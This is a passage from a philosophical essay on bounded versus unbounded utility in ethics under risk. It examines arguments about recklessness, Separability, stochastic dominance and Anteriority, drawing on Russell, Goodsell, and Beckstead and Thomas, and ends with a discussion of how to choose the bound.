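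They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations lived in misery and hid it. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is so close to the bound that even a benefit for everyone alive adds almost no value. Suppose the past contained 300 billion happy lives, unless there was a cover-up, in which case it contained nothing of value on balance. With the exponential function, a small benefit to 10 billion people in the utopia is worth slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving the same benefit to 1,000 people if there was a cover-up. The bound therefore lets a remote possibility decide the choice, which is what it was supposed to prevent.

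We could try to avoid these results by giving each region its own bound. Russell describes a model in which total utility is the sum of two bounded functions, one for value nearby and one for value far away. What happens far away then never affects which local gamble is better. But the location of lives now matters in its own right. If each galaxy's utility is n/(n + k), where n is its number of lives, two galaxies with k lives each have a total utility of 1, while one galaxy with 2k lives and an empty one have only 2/3. If everyone in one of the two galaxies died, no increase in the other's population could make up for it.

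Dividing the world this way also leaves the problem unsolved within each region. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears make a similar criticism of a view that adds up the average well-being of each generation. On that view, the ancient Egyptians don't affect the value of a new life, but other people who seem just as irrelevant do. Likewise, with a separate bound for our galaxy, the value of a gamble would still depend on strangers thousands of light-years away.

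### Whether the bound is on value or on risk

A defender of bounded utility can object that Goodsell misdescribes her view when he says that it makes 99n lives trivial. Suppose that the value of an outcome is the number of happy lives, without limit, and that her utility is the arctangent of that number. The arctangent always increases but never exceeds π/2, about 1.57. This rescaling affects only which risks she takes, so if she knew how things would turn out, she would never let anyone die to provide a chocolate bar. In Goodsell's case, she might say that she cares most about how the nearly empty world turns out, not that the other lives have little value.

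Beckstead and Thomas allow for this interpretation, which they call pure risk aversion, but they think that avoiding recklessness requires too much of it. In one of their examples, someone gets 10^10 years of happy life if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. She can raise the prize for heads to 10^80 years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. She refuses if the utility of 10^10 years is close enough to her bound. With the function x/(x + 100), extended so that equal amounts of happiness and misery have opposite utilities, she accepts at 10^10 years. But once heads gives a trillion years, she won't accept the extra second for any further increase.

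Losses raise a similar problem. Someone who maximizes the expected arctangent would rather face an even chance of any loss, however large, than a guaranteed loss of 1. If the losses are years of torture, it is hard to see this as caution. She could avoid the problem with a utility function that has an upper bound but no lower one, but then she would accept any guaranteed loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome.

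The appeal to risk aversion also depends on how we represent attitudes to risk. Expected utility theory can represent them only through the shape of the utility function. Buchak's theory represents them by weighting probabilities, and its utility function measures how good the outcomes are. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, a bound on utility in that theory is more naturally read as a claim about value, so the original objection about the 99n lives applies again.

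### Principles that unbounded utility also violates

The most important reply to the argument from distant galaxies is that unbounded utility doesn't fully satisfy the principle behind it either. Under that principle, which Russell calls Separability, adding the same background gamble to two options never changes which is better. It is Goodsell's stronger exchange principle applied to different parts of the world. Beckstead and Thomas's argument shows that Separability leads to recklessness if a large enough increase in both the number of lives and their probability is always an improvement.

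But Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance. His proof uses essentially the same gambles as the puzzle about exchanging tickets. Let S be a St Petersburg gamble that pays in happy lives. A and B each have the same probabilities as S, but together they always produce two more lives than two copies of S.

1. Remove one life from every outcome of A and one from every outcome of B. Each reduced gamble is now worse than S, by stochastic dominance.
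2. Put one reduced gamble in our galaxy and the other in a distant one. By Separability, the pair is worse than a copy of S in each galaxy.
3. But the pair produces exactly as many lives as the two copies of S, however the coins land, so it can't be worse.

Russell considers a restricted version of Separability that covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. It is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports recklessness, but he thinks any reason to accept it would probably also support the full principle. If what happens in a distant galaxy is irrelevant, that should hold however many outcomes are possible there.

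Russell also points out that a bounded theory can keep more of these principles than a reckless one. Separability holds without restriction if each region has its own bound. If there is only a single bound on the total, Separability fails, but gains in one place can still make up for a loss in another. Both versions satisfy the Countable Sure-Thing Principle, which unbounded utility violates. Russell considers all the consistent views strange and doesn't choose among them, but his argument is probably the best recent one for taking bounded utility seriously.

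Still, the two sides violate Separability to very different degrees. Expected numbers of lives add up, so someone who maximizes them satisfies the principle whenever the gambles have finite expectations. Someone with a single bound on total value can violate it even in a choice between a sure gain and a coin toss. Russell's proof shows that we can't rely on the general claim that unaffected lives never matter, but the particular reversals in Beckstead and Thomas's examples remain just as hard to accept.

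The same is true of an ethical argument for unbounded utility that starts from what is good for each person. The groups of three suggest such an argument, since the single coin gives everyone a better chance of survival, yet a bound still implies that we should not use it. Harsanyi's theorem shows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if society and every member of a fixed population follow expected utility theory and society respects preferences that everyone shares. If every happy life has the same weight and any number of people could exist, the sum has no upper limit.

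Extending this argument to populations of different sizes requires a principle such as Anteriority. Under Anteriority, two gambles are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, if they exist, the same chance of each level of well-being. Goodsell proved that Anteriority conflicts with stochastic dominance and impartiality, the view that it doesn't matter which people have which level of well-being.

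The gambles A, B and S show why. Suppose everyone on two planets will be equally happy. In the first case, A determines the first planet's population and B the second's. In the second case, S determines both. Each planet's possible inhabitants are numbered, so that the fifth, for example, exists if the population is at least five. Since A, B and S have the same probabilities, everyone has the same chance of existing in both cases, and Anteriority implies that the cases are equally good. But the first case always has two more happy people in total. If that is an improvement, stochastic dominance and impartiality make the first case better.

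The expected number of happy lives satisfies Anteriority as long as it is finite, because it is the sum of everyone's chances of existing. A bounded function of the number of happy lives violates the principle even with two possible people. A coin toss that decides whether both or neither will exist gives each a 50% chance of existing. So does a toss that decides which one will exist, but its expected utility is higher. A bounded utility function can still satisfy Anteriority if it gives people unequal weights with a finite sum, but then it isn't impartial. Goodsell's result therefore rules out using unrestricted Anteriority to argue for unbounded utility, but it gives little support to a bound.

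### Who sets the bound, and where

If bounded utility describes a person's own preferences, her attitude to risk fixes the bound. We could ask how many lives saved for certain would be as good to her as an even chance of saving an unlimited number. In the exponential function, that number is about 0.69k. If the function is meant to determine what we morally ought to do, someone has to give a reason for choosing one value of k over another. For example, saving 7 billion people for certain is better than an even chance of saving 20 billion if k is 10 billion, but worse if k is 100 billion.

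Choosing k also involves a trade-off. A low value makes large numbers of lives count for too little in ordinary gambles, while a high value again lets a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives outweigh the certainty of saving fewer.

| k | Lives for certain that equal an even chance of saving an unlimited number | The same for a one-in-a-million chance | The same for a one-in-a-trillion chance |
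|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6.9 billion | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 trillion | 6.9 trillion | 10 million | 10 |
| 10^30 | 6.9 × 10^29 | 10^24 | 10^18 |

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an informal essay, defends a bound by introspection. Its author tries to imagine an ideal utopia and finds that each improvement adds less than the one before, as if approaching an optimum. Someone who valued only paper clips would not find this, because she could always improve a world by adding more. Beckstead and Thomas, who are skeptical of the idea, cite Bernard Williams for a classic statement of the related view that additional years of happy life have bounded value for the person who lives them.

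A commenter on the essay objects that a bound low enough to matter in practice seems insensitive to large numbers, while a vast one makes no practical difference. The author replies that the bound is far above what humanity can hope to achieve, but not wildly so. Even a bound that high would affect some choices. If k is 10^30, no prize could make a chance of less than 1 in 10^30 worth a single life. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize could still be worth more than the lives of everyone now alive, so this bound would do little to address the concerns of people who reject recklessness because of such gambles.

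The same commenter confuses utility with enthusiasm in predicting that anyone who approached the bound would care less and less about every new thing, until nothing mattered. Someone near the bound can still prefer every improvement as firmly as before. She only becomes less willing to gamble with what she has.

Introspection about utopias is weak evidence for a similar reason. An improvement can seem small because we can't imagine it properly. In an experiment that Russell and Isaacs mention, people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000, but few of them would have said the other 18,000 were worthless. Even an accurate sense that one utopia is only slightly better than another doesn't establish a bound, since an unbounded utility function with diminishing returns would produce the same impression. To find evidence of a bound, the author would have to ask what risk of losing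 the first utopia would be worth taking to reach the second, and whether that risk shrinks toward zero however much better the second becomes.
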